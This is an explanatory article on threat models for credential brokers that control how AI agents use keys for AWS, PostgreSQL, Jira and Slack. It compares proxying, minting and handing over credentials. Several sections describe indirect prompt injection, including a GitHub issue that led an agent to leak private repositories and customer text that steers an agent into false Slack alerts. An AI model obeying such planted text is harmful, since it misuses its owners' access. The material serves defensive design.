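# Threat models for credential brokers that mediate AI agents' access to external services

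## What a credential broker does for an AI agent

A credential broker is a service that holds credentials for other services and decides when, and in what form, an AI agent may use them. A credential is anything a program presents to gain access to a service, such as a password, key or token. An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses which tools and outside services to call, whereas ordinary software follows steps a programmer wrote in advance. Several companies released brokers for agents in 2026 because agents had begun to hold powerful keys while reading text that anyone might have written. A threat model for a broker sets out what can go wrong, who could cause it, and what risk remains even when the defences work.

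Hartman's *Your AI Agent Is an Easily Confused Deputy* describes an operations agent that looks after a company's cloud systems. The agent reads metrics from CloudWatch, the monitoring service of Amazon Web Services (AWS), and queries a PostgreSQL database for application health data. If it finds an anomaly, it opens a ticket in Jira, an issue tracker, and notifies the on-call engineers through Slack. The simplest setup gives the agent four long-lived credentials: an AWS access key, a database username and password, a Jira token and a Slack token. The agent then has access to all four credentials all the time, even when it is only reading metrics. Anyone who takes control of the agent or copies its configuration file gains access to all four services.

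Behind a broker the same agent starts with none of them. Hartman, an instructor at the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, worked out the design in *Credential Broker for Agents (CB4A)* (2026). To read the metrics, the agent sends the broker proof of which program it is, together with a structured request to read CloudWatch metrics for the production account. The policy decision point, the part of the broker that allows, refuses or escalates a request, checks whether this agent may do that and whether the request fits its usual behaviour. If so, the credential delivery point, the part that reads stored credentials from an encrypted vault, obtains a temporary AWS credential that permits reading metrics and nothing else, and that stops working after 60 seconds. For the database query the agent has to come back and ask again. (Other brokers attach the real key to the agent's request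 on its way out, or hand over the long-lived key and revoke it afterwards.)

Hartman argues that an attacker who hijacks the agent at this point gets one read-only token with less than a minute left, and cannot move on to the database, Jira or Slack because those credentials do not exist yet. This is true of an attacker who only steals the token, but one who still controls the agent can have it request the next credential, and the broker will grant whatever its policy allows that agent. The broker's limits on a hijacked agent therefore depend on its policy as well as the token's short life.

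### Keys, tokens and identities

An API key is a string that a service accepts in place of a login. It is a bearer token, which means it works for whoever holds it. The service cannot distinguish the intended agent from a compromised one because it checks only possession, according to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026). If someone copies the operations agent's Jira token to another machine, Jira will treat calls from that machine as the agent's own.

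OAuth is a family of standards that lets a person authorise an application to act for them at another service without giving it their password. For example, the engineer who sets up an agent approves access on a Slack consent page, and Slack issues an access token, which the application sends with each call. Many services also issue a refresh token, which the application uses to get a new access token when the old one expires. A refresh token usually lasts much longer than an access token, so it is more valuable to a thief. Most access tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who has them. A key-bound token works only if the caller proves that it holds a particular private key, but the target service has to support this.

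The scope of a credential is the set of actions and resources it permits. A broker's policy for Slack might simply grant "read and write", or it might allow writing only in the engineering channel. Hartman leaves the choice to the administrator. But when the broker issues a token for direct use, the token's scope can only be as narrow as the target service's permission system allows.

Token exchange swaps one token for another, usually one with fewer permissions. The new token can name both a subject, the person on whose behalf the call is made, and an actor, the party making it (Ganesan, 2026, *Agent Authenticator*). If an engineer asks the operations agent to look into an outage, the exchanged token can name the engineer as subject and the agent as actor. Token exchange works only if the target service supports it. Posta (2026), writing about the open-source gateway agentgateway in *Credential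 Injection Patterns for AI Agents*, notes that a company login can't be exchanged for a Slack or Jira token. The user has to consent once in a browser, and the resulting token has to be stored. The broker therefore still has to protect a stored token for two of the agent's four services.

The broker also has to identify the program making each request. Giving the agent a password for the broker would leave it with another secret to protect. Workload identity avoids this by giving a running program a cryptographic identity after another system has checked its environment. SPIFFE is an open standard for such identities, and SPIRE is software that issues them. In CB4A, an identity lasts one hour by default, after which the agent has to pass the check again. Malnick (2026), in *1Password Credential Broker is now in public preview*, compares the identity to a digital badge, such as the token GitHub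 signs to identify the repository, branch and workflow of a job running on its automation service. The identity doesn't show what text the program has just read, which matters a great deal for an agent.

### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

Prompt injection is an attack that places text where an agent will read it, so that the agent follows the attacker's instructions. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes direct injection, where the attacker can write into the agent's input, from indirect injection, where the attacker plants instructions in a web page or document that the agent later retrieves. The operations agent faces indirect injection in its ordinary work, because its database may hold text that customers typed and a Jira ticket holds whatever its reporter wrote. Instructions hidden in either could change what the agent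 does next with AWS or Slack.

This can do damage without anyone stealing a key, because the agent already has the authority and the attacker only needs to direct it. Security engineers call a program in that position a confused deputy, because it uses its legitimate authority for someone who lacks it. The problem is older than agents. Hartman recalls that in February 2024, Brandon Evans and Eric Johnson reported a flaw in Microsoft Defender for Cloud, a security scanner with access to all of its customers' cloud accounts. Under certain conditions, the scanner could disclose one customer's security findings to outsiders. Microsoft rated the flaw critical.

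Text that an agent reads can confuse it into misusing its access. Ganesan lists a 2025 incident in which an attacker planted instructions in an issue on a public GitHub repository. An agent that read the issue then opened the user's private repositories and copied what it found into a public pull request. Ganesan identifies the root cause as a single token that covered every repository the user could reach. A broker that only hid this token from the agent would not have prevented the leak, because the token permitted every call the agent made. Preventing it would have required a narrower scope.

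### From secrets managers to brokers

Companies have long used secrets managers, such as HashiCorp Vault and AWS Secrets Manager, to keep keys out of source code. A program proves its identity, and the manager checks that the program may have the secret before handing it over. Vault 1.21 accepts SPIFFE identities directly, as *AI Identity* (2026) notes, so an agent no longer needs a separate credential to authenticate to Vault. The program still ends up holding the secret.

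That arrangement assumes that the program will use the secret only as its code specifies. The assumption is reasonable for conventional software, which follows a fixed path and handles a customer's comment as data. But an agent's next action depends on the text it reads, so it can pass the identity check legitimately, receive the secret, and then read a sentence that tells it to send the secret elsewhere. Infisical's *Credential Brokering for AI Agents, Explained* describes a crude form of this attack, in which an attacker gets an agent to dump all its environment variables, the settings a program receives when it starts, which often include keys. *CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026) attributes the failure to giving an agent direct access to a credential, which lets the agent reveal it as well as use it.

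In *Delegation Without Trust*, Dantuluri and Sundi (2026) turn this into a design standard. They consider a system well governed only if an agent cannot exceed its explicitly delegated authority even when an attacker fully controls its model's output. They work for VotalAI, which sells this kind of control layer, but the standard is useful apart from the product because it rules out any design in which the model's judgement is the last check before a sensitive action.

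Brokers for agents put that check, and usually the key as well, outside the agent. *Caging the Agents* (March 2026) described this design for a fleet of healthcare agents, after an audit found credentials in shell start-up files, configuration files that any user of the machine could read, and project settings. A small companion process beside each agent holds the keys and adds them to outgoing requests. Infisical, which makes a secrets manager, built a similar open-source broker called Agent Vault. The agent gets a placeholder instead of a GitHub token, for example, and the broker substitutes the real token once the request has left the agent's machine. Infisical lists comparable mechanisms from Anthropic, Vercel, Cloudflare and LangChain. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) describes another from Corvic, in which the agent's code receives only the names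 of connections, and the platform adds each connection's key to requests for its declared host.

Larger vendors followed during the year. 1Password opened a private beta of its Credential Broker on 15 June 2026 and moved it to public preview on 28 July, with general availability planned for late 2026. Kong made its Token Vault generally available in November (Mitchell, 2026, *Kong launches Token Vault to secure AI agent access*). Kong's product supplies the credential when the call is made, and the agent never has it. In 1Password's, by Malnick's own description, the workload holds the secret throughout the job. Anyone assessing a product sold as a credential broker should therefore find out early whether the key reaches the agent.

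CB4A, dated 29 March 2026, is the most detailed public design that includes a threat model. Hartman motivates it with an attack that month on LiteLLM, a gateway that holds companies' keys for AI providers. Malicious versions of LiteLLM harvested credentials from the machines that ran them, and he cites an estimate of about 500,000 affected corporate identities. The attack shows why gathering long-lived keys in one place is dangerous. A broker gathers them too, and Posta says his own design creates a high-value target.

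CB4A is an Internet-Draft, a type of document that looks more official than it is. Internet-Drafts are working documents of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which standardises internet protocols. Hartman submitted CB4A as an individual. The IETF has not endorsed it, it belongs to no publication stream, and no area director has taken responsibility for it. According to its front matter, it is inappropriate to cite an Internet-Draft other than as "work in progress". It was due to expire on 30 September 2026, and no second version appears to have followed. It also shows small signs of being unfinished, such as an abstract that mentions ten threats and an appendix that lists eleven. Competing proposals include Sweeney's *Credential Delegation Protocol for AI Agents in Multi-System Environments* (2026), another individual draft. A threat-model author can borrow CB4A's structure and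 test its arguments, but a claim of compliance with CB4A provides no assurance.

### How agents get their credentials now

Most measurements concern the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024 for connecting language models to tools. An MCP server is the program that provides the tools. One server might give the operations agent its Jira functions and another its database queries. The server usually needs its own credential for the service behind it. Trail of Bits' *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025) found that most servers, including the official ones for Google Maps, PostgreSQL and GitLab, took this credential from command-line arguments or environment variables, often filled from a configuration file.

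The most cited figures come from *State of MCP Server Security 2025* (Skverer, 2025), published by the security company Astrix. Skverer's team collected 5,205 open-source repositories from GitHub and used a language model to read their README files, which introduce a program and explain how to install it. By this analysis, 88% of the servers need credentials. About 53% rely on static API keys or personal access tokens, which are long-lived keys that carry a user's own permissions, and 8.5% use OAuth. Of the servers that use API keys, 79% take them from environment variables.

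These numbers are less reliable than later citations suggest. Ganesan cites them as an analysis of 5,205 servers, but about 30% of the repositories contained no real server, which leaves roughly 3,600. The language model could not name the credential type for 26.4% of servers. README files also record what an author recommends, which may differ from what a company deploys. Astrix released a tool for the problem alongside the report. These limits don't change the direction of the finding, because static credentials outnumber OAuth by about six to one among the servers whose credential type the model could name.

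Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, used internet-wide search engines and test connections to find 7,973 live remote servers. Of these, 40.55% exposed their tools with no authentication, 30.45% used OAuth and 29% used static tokens or keys. Skverer examined what credential a server needs for a service such as Jira, while Zhou and colleagues examined what a client must present to use the server at all. A server can do well on one measure and badly on the other, so the higher OAuth share is not evidence of progress since Skverer's count. *Exposed by Design* (2026) found a much worse result for client authentication in a far smaller sample, with no OAuth on 380 of 414 audited servers.

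OAuth alone does not guarantee secure authentication. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 servers that used it and found at least one authentication flaw in each. Static keys also continue to leak publicly. Ganesan cites a 2026 survey of public GitHub that found 24,008 secrets in MCP configuration files, 2,117 of them still valid.

### What a threat model contains

A threat model starts from assets, the things worth protecting. For the operations agent, these include the four stored credentials, any short-lived tokens in circulation, the data and accounts behind them, and the record of who did what. The model then lists the adversaries and what each can do, since someone who can write a Jira ticket has very different powers from someone who runs code on the agent's machine. Assumptions are what the author takes as given. Threats are the ways an adversary could reach an asset, defences are the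 measures against those threats, and residual risk is what can still go wrong when the defences work as intended.

A threat model's assumptions deserve as close a reading as its threats. Zhou and colleagues assume that the remote server, the encrypted connection, and the user's browser and device are uncompromised, and that the attacker can send arbitrary requests and lure users to malicious pages. These assumptions suit a study of login flows, but a broker threat model that copied them would leave out an attacker who breaks into the server that holds the keys.

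Hartman gives each threat in CB4A a target, a severity, a mitigation and a residual risk. He rates a compromise of the credential delivery point as critical, and the mitigations include erasing each long-lived credential from memory as soon as the broker has used it to issue a short-lived token. The residual risk is that the credential must still be in memory briefly while the broker issues the token, which Hartman calls irreducible for any broker that works this way.

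## Components, trust boundaries and ways of delivering a credential

A threat model for a broker starts with a diagram of the system, because every threat concerns a component or a connection between components. The diagram shows the programs, the secrets and records each one holds, and the trust boundaries, where one side must not accept data from the other without checking it. A good way to find the components is to trace a single request from start to finish, since everything it touches belongs on the diagram.

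### One request through CB4A

In CB4A, the operations agent's request to read CloudWatch metrics goes through nine steps:

1. The agent fills in a structured request, called a Task Request Envelope. It states the service, action, resource and scope the agent wants, how long the token should last, and why the agent wants it. The agent signs the request with its workload identity.
2. The agent sends the request to the policy decision point over a connection on which both sides present certificates. SPIRE checked the agent's machine and process before it issued the agent's certificate.
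3. The policy decision point compares the request with its rules and with the agent's past behaviour. It approves, refuses or escalates the request, and it can narrow the scope. Riskier requests wait for a person to approve them.
4. After an approval, the policy decision point sends a signed decision to the credential delivery point, which acts only on signed decisions.
5. The credential delivery point reads the long-lived credential from the vault, uses it to obtain a short-lived token from AWS, and erases its own copy.
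6. The credential delivery point returns the token to the agent.
7. The agent calls CloudWatch directly with the token.
8. The token expires. The agent cannot renew it and has to request another.
9. The broker records the whole chain in a log that accepts additions but no changes.

The policy decision point must ignore the agent's stated reason, because an attacker who controls the agent can write a convincing one. Hartman keeps the reason in the request only so that investigators can read it after an incident.

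Step 7 conflicts with another part of the draft, where Hartman recommends network rules that block agents from reaching brokered services directly, so that a compromised agent can't bypass the broker. An agent that holds an AWS token has to reach AWS directly to use it. The drawing therefore has to show the connection for each service separately, open if the agent gets its own token and blocked if the broker makes the call.

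The draft also leaves open how often the agent has to prove its identity. Hartman requires a fresh check when a token expires, but the identity it produces lasts an hour by default. With 60-second tokens, the agent must either repeat the check every minute or reuse the same identity for an hour. Reusing it lets an attacker who has stolen the identity's private key request new tokens for the rest of that hour.

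Logging is harder than step 9 suggests. CB4A's log format has an entry type for the use of a credential, but when the agent calls AWS directly, the broker can record only that it issued a token. Records of use have to come from AWS's own logs, so those logs belong on the drawing too.

### The assets

Each step involves something worth protecting:

| Asset | Where it is | What an attacker gains |
|---|---|---|
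| The agent's identity and its private key | The agent's machine | Can make requests as that agent until the identity expires |
| The key that signs workload identities | The identity system | Can create a valid identity for any agent |
| Policy rules and records of past behaviour | Stores that the policy decision point reads | By changing them, can have the broker approve requests it should refuse |
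| The key that signs approvals | The policy decision point | Can forge approvals that the credential delivery point accepts |
| Approvers' accounts and devices | The approval service | Can approve risky requests in a person's name |
| Long-lived keys and passwords | The vault, and briefly the credential delivery point | Everything these credentials permit, until someone replaces them |
| Refresh tokens | The vault | New access tokens, until someone revokes the refresh token |
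| Issued tokens and any private keys they depend on | The agent's memory | Access within the token's scope until it expires |
| The audit log | Storage outside the broker | By changing it, can hide an attack; by reading it, learns which agents reach which services |

An inventory of secrets would omit the policy rules and the log. Reading the rules would help an attacker little, but changing them would make the broker approve the attacker's requests through its normal process.

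The credential a broker uses to issue tokens should also have its own entry, because it is often more powerful than the tokens. For example, to create temporary database logins, the broker needs an account that is allowed to create logins. The operations agent never needed that permission, so the broker has added a credential more dangerous than the database password it replaced.

### The trust boundaries

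Hartman lists five boundaries and what an attacker gains by compromising the component named first:

| Boundary | What it separates | What a compromise yields |
|---|---|---|
| Agent / SPIRE's local identity service | The program from its identity | The agent's identity, until it expires |
| SPIRE's local identity service / policy decision point | Identity from policy | The ability to submit requests but not approve them |
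| Policy decision point / credential delivery point | Policy from credentials | Approval decisions but no credentials |
| Credential delivery point / vault | Delivery from storage | Active credentials, within the access rules of the vault's hardware |
| Policy decision point / approval service | Automatic from human approval | Automatic approvals only |

The template is good, but some of its entries are optimistic. For example, a compromised policy decision point holds no credentials, but it can still sign approvals that the credential delivery point will accept.

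The table also leaves out several boundaries. It has no row for the audit log, although Hartman requires elsewhere that the log sit across a separate boundary from both the policy decision point and the credential delivery point. It also has no row for the target service, so it doesn't cover what a call returns. That is a serious gap for the operations agent, because a prompt injection in a database record or a Jira ticket would reach the agent in the returned data even if the broker approved every credential correctly.

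Another trust boundary can be drawn inside the agent, between its program and the language model. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as an ordinary program that sends text to a language model, receives the model's choice of tool, and makes the call. It allows the program to hold short-lived credentials but forbids giving any to the model. CB4A treats the program and the model as one component. If they are separated, the program can keep its AWS token in a variable and leave it out of everything it sends to the model. This works only if the model cannot otherwise read the program's memory or settings. An agent that lets its model run shell commands may have no such boundary, because a command could print the token.

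Which boundaries are real also depends on where the components run. Hartman describes a home version that runs on one computer, with a single process serving as both the credential delivery point and the vault. He says the trust model is the same as in a large company. This is hard to accept, because merging the two removes one of his own five boundaries, and an attacker with administrator rights on that computer can reach every component. If an outside company hosts the broker, the customer has to trust that company with its stored credentials, so the diagram needs a boundary between customer and provider and another between the provider's customers.

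### Proxying, minting and handing over

CB4A defines three ways of delivering a credential, and the choice decides which of these boundaries the credential crosses.

In proxying, the agent sends its request to the broker without the real credential. The broker checks a session token that identifies the agent, adds the credential, forwards the request to the target service and returns the response. The target service needs no special features, because it receives an ordinary authenticated request. The broker can inspect and filter everything that passes, so it can enforce rules that the service's own permissions cannot express. For example, it could limit the agent to posting in one Slack channel even if the stored token works in every channel. To enforce such rules, the broker has to understand each service's request format. Every call also takes two network hops instead of one, and all access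 stops if the broker fails.

Minting, the model in the nine steps above, requires a target service that can issue short-lived credentials. AWS's Security Token Service issues temporary keys and lets the broker attach a policy that narrows them further. GitHub issues an installed app short-lived tokens limited to particular repositories. Minting adds a delay once per token, after which the agent calls the service at full speed. An agent that cannot reach the broker can keep working only until its current token expires, so the advantage Hartman cites, the absence of a single point of failure, lasts only that long.

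Handing over means that the broker gives the agent the long-lived credential itself and schedules its revocation for the end of the task. This works with any service that lets the broker revoke keys, and it adds almost no delay. But it is the weakest model, because the credential stays valid indefinitely if revocation fails. Hartman reserves it for old services with no alternative and flags each use in the log.

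Hartman compares the models mainly by what the agent holds. A threat model also needs the broker's side:

| | Proxying | Minting | Handing over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent holds | A token for the broker only | A short-lived credential for the service | The long-lived credential |
| Target service must support | Nothing special | Short-lived credentials | Revocation of keys |
| Added delay | On every call | Once per token | Almost none |
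| Thief who copies the agent's credential gets | Calls through the broker, if the thief can reach it and the token is not key-bound | Direct access within the token's scope until it expires | Full access until revocation |
| Attacker inside the broker gets | Stored credentials and the contents of all traffic | Stored credentials as the broker uses them, and any token it can issue | Stored credentials as the broker uses them |

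Hartman describes the damage from a compromise under proxying as minimal. That is fair for a stolen credential, but it understates the damage from a hijacked agent, which can still make every call the policy permits under any of the three models.

### The dispute over the default

Hartman recommends minting wherever the target service supports it. Posta argues that most companies today should start with proxying instead. His company, Solo, sells a proxying gateway, so he has an interest in the answer, but anyone can check the fact behind his main argument. CB4A relies on key-bound tokens to make stolen tokens useless, yet most services do not check any binding on the API keys and OAuth tokens they accept. A minted token for such a service expires sooner than the stored key, but it is just as easy to steal and use until then.

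The two positions are close in practice, because Hartman already uses the proxy for services that can't check key-bound tokens, and the draft's security section makes key binding mandatory. If Posta is right about how few services can check these tokens, a company that follows those rules will end up proxying most of its traffic. However, the draft's minimum version omits key binding, so a company could issue plain bearer tokens and still meet the lowest tier. The threat model should therefore record whether each service's issued token is key-bound, because you can't tell from the name of the delivery model.

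Sweeney goes further than Posta and makes proxying the rule. In his protocol, an agent holds an opaque label for the stored credential and a delegation token that lists permitted operations and can cap the number of calls. The broker checks the token, confirms that the agent holds the matching private key, makes the call and returns only the response. Agents would receive tokens to use directly only at services that later add support for the protocol. A compromised agent cannot expose the real credential, but an attacker who copies both the delegation token and its private key can use the broker until the token expires, which may take up to an hour. Sweeney's claim that a compromised agent has nothing to steal therefore holds only for the stored credential.

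Posta similarly claims that nothing on the agent's side is worth stealing, but the claim is weaker for his design. His agent presents a login token from the company's identity provider, the service that handles employees' sign-ins, and the gateway adds whatever credential each call needs. If that login token is a bearer token, anyone who copies it and can reach the gateway can use every service connected for that user. CB4A's proxy avoids this by requiring a key-bound token from the agent. A company can do the same even if its target services don't support key-bound tokens, because it controls both the agent and the gateway.

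The best argument for minting is that the service's data doesn't pass through the broker. A proxy for the operations agent's database would handle every customer record the agent reads, so a break-in at the proxy would expose those records as well as the keys. Minting is therefore reasonable when the service can issue a narrow credential and the agent's program can keep it away from the model. If either condition fails, Posta's case is stronger.

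### Why consent leaves tokens in the broker

A broker that proxies calls needs a credential to attach to them, and GitHub, Slack and Jira issue one for a user only after that user consents in a browser. Posta describes how his gateway obtains this consent. An employee first signs in to the gateway through the company's identity provider. When her agent first calls GitHub, the gateway finds no token for her, so it rejects the call and returns a link. She opens the link and consents, and the gateway stores the resulting access and refresh tokens under her identity. It attaches the access token to later calls. The gateway therefore builds up a database of every user's tokens for every connected service.

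Hartman lists GitHub among the services that support minting, but is describing a different kind of token. GitHub can issue short-lived tokens to an app that an organisation has installed, and these act as the app, not as Alice. The broker still has to keep a secret in its vault, the private key with which the app requests these tokens.

ID-JAG is an attempt to replace the consent screen. Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell (2026), in *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant*, define it in a draft that an IETF working group has adopted, which gives it more standing than CB4A. It applies when the application and the target service both use the same identity provider for sign-in. If a broker acts as the application and Slack as the target service, access takes four steps:

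1. The user signs in through the identity provider. The broker receives a signed statement of who the user is, and possibly a refresh token.
2. The broker sends either one back to the identity provider and asks for a grant addressed to Slack. The identity provider checks the company's policy before issuing it.
3. The broker presents the grant to Slack's authorization server, along with the broker's own client credentials, and receives an access token.
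4. The broker calls Slack with the access token.

The user never sees a consent screen at Slack. An administrator decides in advance which connections to allow. Okta, an identity provider vendor, says in its developer documentation that its server issues grants only for access allowed in that connection. Slack still decides whether to honour the grant and what the token permits.

ID-JAG changes who authorises access, but the broker still has to store credentials. In the draft's example, the grant lasts five minutes and the access token 24 hours, so the broker has to keep the access token between calls. Parecki and colleagues advise the target service against issuing a refresh token, which removes one long-lived secret. But to continue after the user's sign-in expires, the broker needs a refresh token from the identity provider. It also needs its client credentials for each target service.

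The store becomes more dangerous in one respect, because a stolen identity provider refresh token can produce a grant for every service that the policy allows the user to reach through the broker, whereas a stolen Jira refresh token opens only Jira. The thief would also need the broker's client credentials, but those are stored in the same place. However, an administrator can stop new grants for all services at once by revoking a single refresh token. Access tokens already issued may keep working until they expire.

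ID-JAG also works only where the target service accepts it. Posta wrote in July 2026 that few providers did, and that GitHub would not. In June, Okta (2026) had announced a longer list of services that accept this kind of access, in *Okta advances the industry standard for secure AI agent connections*. The list included Slack and Atlassian, the maker of Jira, but not GitHub. This weakens Posta's objection about adoption for two of the operations agent's four services. However, Okta is a vendor, and it warns that some features may arrive late or never. Slack's statement in the announcement also refers specifically to Slack's MCP server. WorkOS, which sells sign-in software, points out that each listed application has to accept the grant and issue its own access token, so a company should test the exact interface its agent will call.

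ID-JAG also begins with a signed-in user, but the operations agent may find an anomaly overnight, when no user is present. It could use a refresh token from an engineer's earlier sign-in, but its tickets would then appear under the name of an engineer who was not involved. Kasselman and colleagues distinguish access that a user delegates from access that an agent obtains for itself, and the second description fits an unattended agent better. They note that a more general form of cross-domain authorisation does not need a user's sign-in, but the target service has to support that as well.

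### A delivery model for each of the four services

None of the four services needs handing over. A reasonable division is to mint credentials for AWS and PostgreSQL and to proxy Jira and Slack:

| Service | Model | Agent holds | Broker keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| CloudWatch | Minting | Temporary AWS keys that can only read metrics | The AWS identity that may request those keys |
| PostgreSQL | Minting | A temporary login that can only read the health tables | A database account that can create such logins |
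| Jira | Proxying | A key-bound token for the broker | An access token and a refresh token |
| Slack | Proxying | A key-bound token for the broker | A Slack token for the agent's own account |

AWS itself can issue temporary keys with narrow permissions. Callers also sign each AWS request with a secret key, so a proxy would have to sign every request again. If the broker runs inside AWS, it can use an identity that AWS supplies, so the vault needs no long-lived AWS key.

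The choice is less clear for PostgreSQL. It uses its own network protocol, so a gateway built for web requests can't attach a password to a query. Minting avoids that problem and keeps customer records out of the broker, but the broker then needs the account that creates logins. A company that already runs a database proxy could instead store a fixed read-only password there. That password is less powerful than the login-creating account, but every record would then pass through the proxy.

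For Jira and Slack, the proxy can limit the agent to creating tickets in one project and posting to the on-call channel, even if the stored tokens allow much more. Both tokens should belong to accounts made for the agent, so that its tickets and messages appear under its own name. Someone has to complete the consent in advance, because nobody will be there at night to open the link.

These choices determine the connections on the diagram. The agent needs open network paths to AWS, PostgreSQL and the broker, but its paths to Jira and Slack should be closed. One trust boundary separates the agent's program from its language model, because the program now holds temporary credentials for AWS and the database. Another surrounds the vault, which only the credential delivery point may reach, and a third surrounds the audit log. The log must also include records from AWS and PostgreSQL, because the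 broker cannot record what the agent does there.

The last trust boundary is on the return path from each service, because a response may contain text that an outsider wrote. The riskiest route in the diagram runs from a customer's comment in PostgreSQL, through the model, and out through the proxy to Slack. The agent queries the database directly, so the comment bypasses the broker, and the policy allows the outgoing message.

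## Choosing adversaries, assumptions and security goals

The diagram of the operations agent's system shows what an attacker could reach. A threat model also has to specify who the attacker is, which parts of the system are trusted, and what the broker must guarantee. Published threat models for agent credentials differ on these points, and the differences largely explain which threats each one identifies.

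### Starting from components or from attackers

Hartman takes each trust boundary and data flow in CB4A and asks how it could fail. This suits a broker because it covers parts that well-known attacks rarely involve, such as the approval service and the audit log. It works less well for failures where every component works as intended. None of his eleven threats covers an agent that reads a planted instruction and misuses access the broker was right to grant. The closest is a hijacked agent that shapes its requests to get automatic approval. Elsewhere in the draft he recommends watching for requests that don't fit the agent's task, but he doesn't say what risk would remain. The list also omits break-ins at the identity system and the vault, although both appear in his table of trust boundaries.

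Hartman says he classifies threats by attacker as well as by target, but his entries have no field for the attacker. Token theft shows why they need one. Someone who finds a key-bound token in a log file can't use it without the private key, but malicious code that can read the agent's memory may copy both. Hartman treats the theft of both as a residual risk, though for malicious code it may be no harder than stealing the token alone.

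Ganesan starts from attackers instead. He studied five incidents, grouped their causes, and named four adversaries:

- someone who writes text that the agent reads, such as an issue or a web page
- malicious code on the agent's machine that runs with the same user permissions
- a network attacker who runs servers the agent might contact, and who can replay what those servers receive
- someone who controls the software image of a cloud machine where the agent runs, but not the hardware beneath it

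Malicious code on the agent's machine is a realistic adversary. In the 2025 attack on Nx, a set of software development tools, malicious package versions collected 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developer machines. They also used AI command-line tools already installed there to search for secrets. Ganesan names this adversary, so he can say exactly what a defence does against it. If a security chip holds the agent's private key, the malicious code can't copy the key, but it can still request signatures from the program that controls the chip. That program therefore has to check which process made each request.

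Starting from incidents can also leave gaps, because the threat model may miss kinds of attack that those incidents didn't include. All five of Ganesan's incidents involved coding agents or developers' credentials, and none of his adversaries breaks into the service that stores the keys. Hartman was motivated by the attack on LiteLLM, which gathers keys in one place, and he lists broker compromise as his first threat. A team that starts from incidents should therefore include attacks on both credential stores and agents.

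### Assuming that the attacker controls the model

Dantuluri and Sundi's design standard is to assume that an attacker who plants text fully controls the model's output, however unlikely that is. Under this assumption, a customer who types a comment into the operations agent's database can choose every request the agent sends to the broker, word every Slack message, and stop the agent from reporting an anomaly.

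This assumption is the right one for judging how far damage can spread, because a filter that stops most attacks does nothing to limit the damage from one that succeeds. Models resist many planted instructions and filters catch others, but an attacker can try many times, and the company may later switch to a model that resists less well. Dantuluri and Sundi also cite Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, who argue in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) that this vulnerability may be permanent. A filter's success rate should be used to estimate how often an attack will work.

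Dantuluri and Sundi treat keeping access decisions outside the model as the requirement on which their others depend.

The assumption covers control of the model's output, but not of the agent's program. If the model can run shell commands, controlling its output also gives control of the program, but the operations agent doesn't need shell commands. If the company withholds that tool, the threat model can treat a hostile customer and malicious code on the machine as separate adversaries.

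In *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026) trust the service that issues credentials, the target services' own access checks, the store of policy settings and the log. They distrust the model, everything it reads, any sub-agents (agents that the main agent gives work to), tool servers and advisers built on language models, all of which may be hostile.

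Two items on that second list are easy to overlook. The agent's Jira tool server may hold its own credential, which anyone who compromises the server can use. Some brokers might also use a second language model to check whether a request looks safe. An attacker may be able to influence that model too, so the broker can let it refuse requests but shouldn't let it approve any that the policy would block.

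### Setting security goals

A security goal is a statement that should remain true whatever the chosen adversaries do. Dantuluri and Sundi set five:

- A hijacked agent cannot use more authority than someone explicitly delegated to it.
- When one agent delegates to another, authority can only shrink.
- A stolen credential does not work away from the program that received it.
- The company can promptly revoke a compromised agent's authority.
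- The company can trace every privileged action back through the chain of delegation.

The paper uses these goals to derive eight requirements, such as short-lived credentials and decisions made outside the model. It marks which of its four threats each requirement addresses. The threats are the confused deputy, token theft, an injected agent that gains extra permissions, and a compromised sub-agent. This cross-reference is worth copying because it exposes unaddressed threats and unnecessary requirements.

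However, the five goals don't fully cover the confused deputy, because the first goal only forbids actions beyond the agent's authority, and a confused deputy acts within it. Suppose a customer's comment leads the operations agent to post a false alert in the on-call channel. This attack violates none of the goals, since the agent is allowed to post there, nobody has stolen a credential, and the log accurately records what happened.

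Preventing it requires a security goal that specifies which information may influence which actions. Dantuluri and Sundi acknowledge that information-flow controls are a separate layer that complements theirs. Parkinson and colleagues come closer to such a goal with a rule that no session may combine untrusted input, sensitive data, and a channel that sends data out or changes something. A session keeps each of these properties until the agent's context is discarded, even after the agent gives up the permission that introduced it.

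The operations agent breaks this rule in its ordinary work because it reads customers' comments and records and then writes to Jira and Slack. Applied strictly, the rule would stop the agent from opening a ticket after querying this data. The company could follow the rule by removing customer-written text from what the agent can read, as long as no other untrusted text reaches it.

Parkinson and colleagues also set a numerical goal. Each extra permission has a weight, for example 1 for reading and 3 for writing, and holding it uses up a budget that refills over time. Over *t* minutes, the sum of each permission's weight times the minutes the agent holds it cannot exceed *b* + *rt* + *d*, where *b* is the starting budget, *r* is the refill per minute, and *d* is any extra budget the owner approves. With their illustrative values of 600 for a full budget and 5 for the refill, the limit for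 an hour is 900 if the owner adds nothing. This allows the agent to hold at most 15 extra read permissions for the whole hour, and usually fewer, because permissions use up more of the budget with repeated requests and as the session approaches a forbidden combination.

This goal is precise enough to test, although nobody has yet built the system. But Parkinson and colleagues acknowledge that it limits exposure, not harm. An agent can leak a database in seconds, so a budget measured in minutes does little to protect the operations agent's most sensitive records.

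### What the OAuth threat models cover

Brokers rely heavily on OAuth, which has had a detailed threat model for more than a decade. *OAuth 2.0 Threat Model and Security Considerations* (Lodderstedt, McGloin and Hunt, 2013) lists 50 threats, covering the protocol from the client application to the target service. Half of them concern the stage at which an application obtains authorisation, usually from a user. The assumed attacker has unlimited resources, controls the network between the client and both the authorisation server and the target service, and may collude with two of these three parties against the third. The document also lists the secrets each party stores, which is a good starting point for an inventory of a broker's assets.

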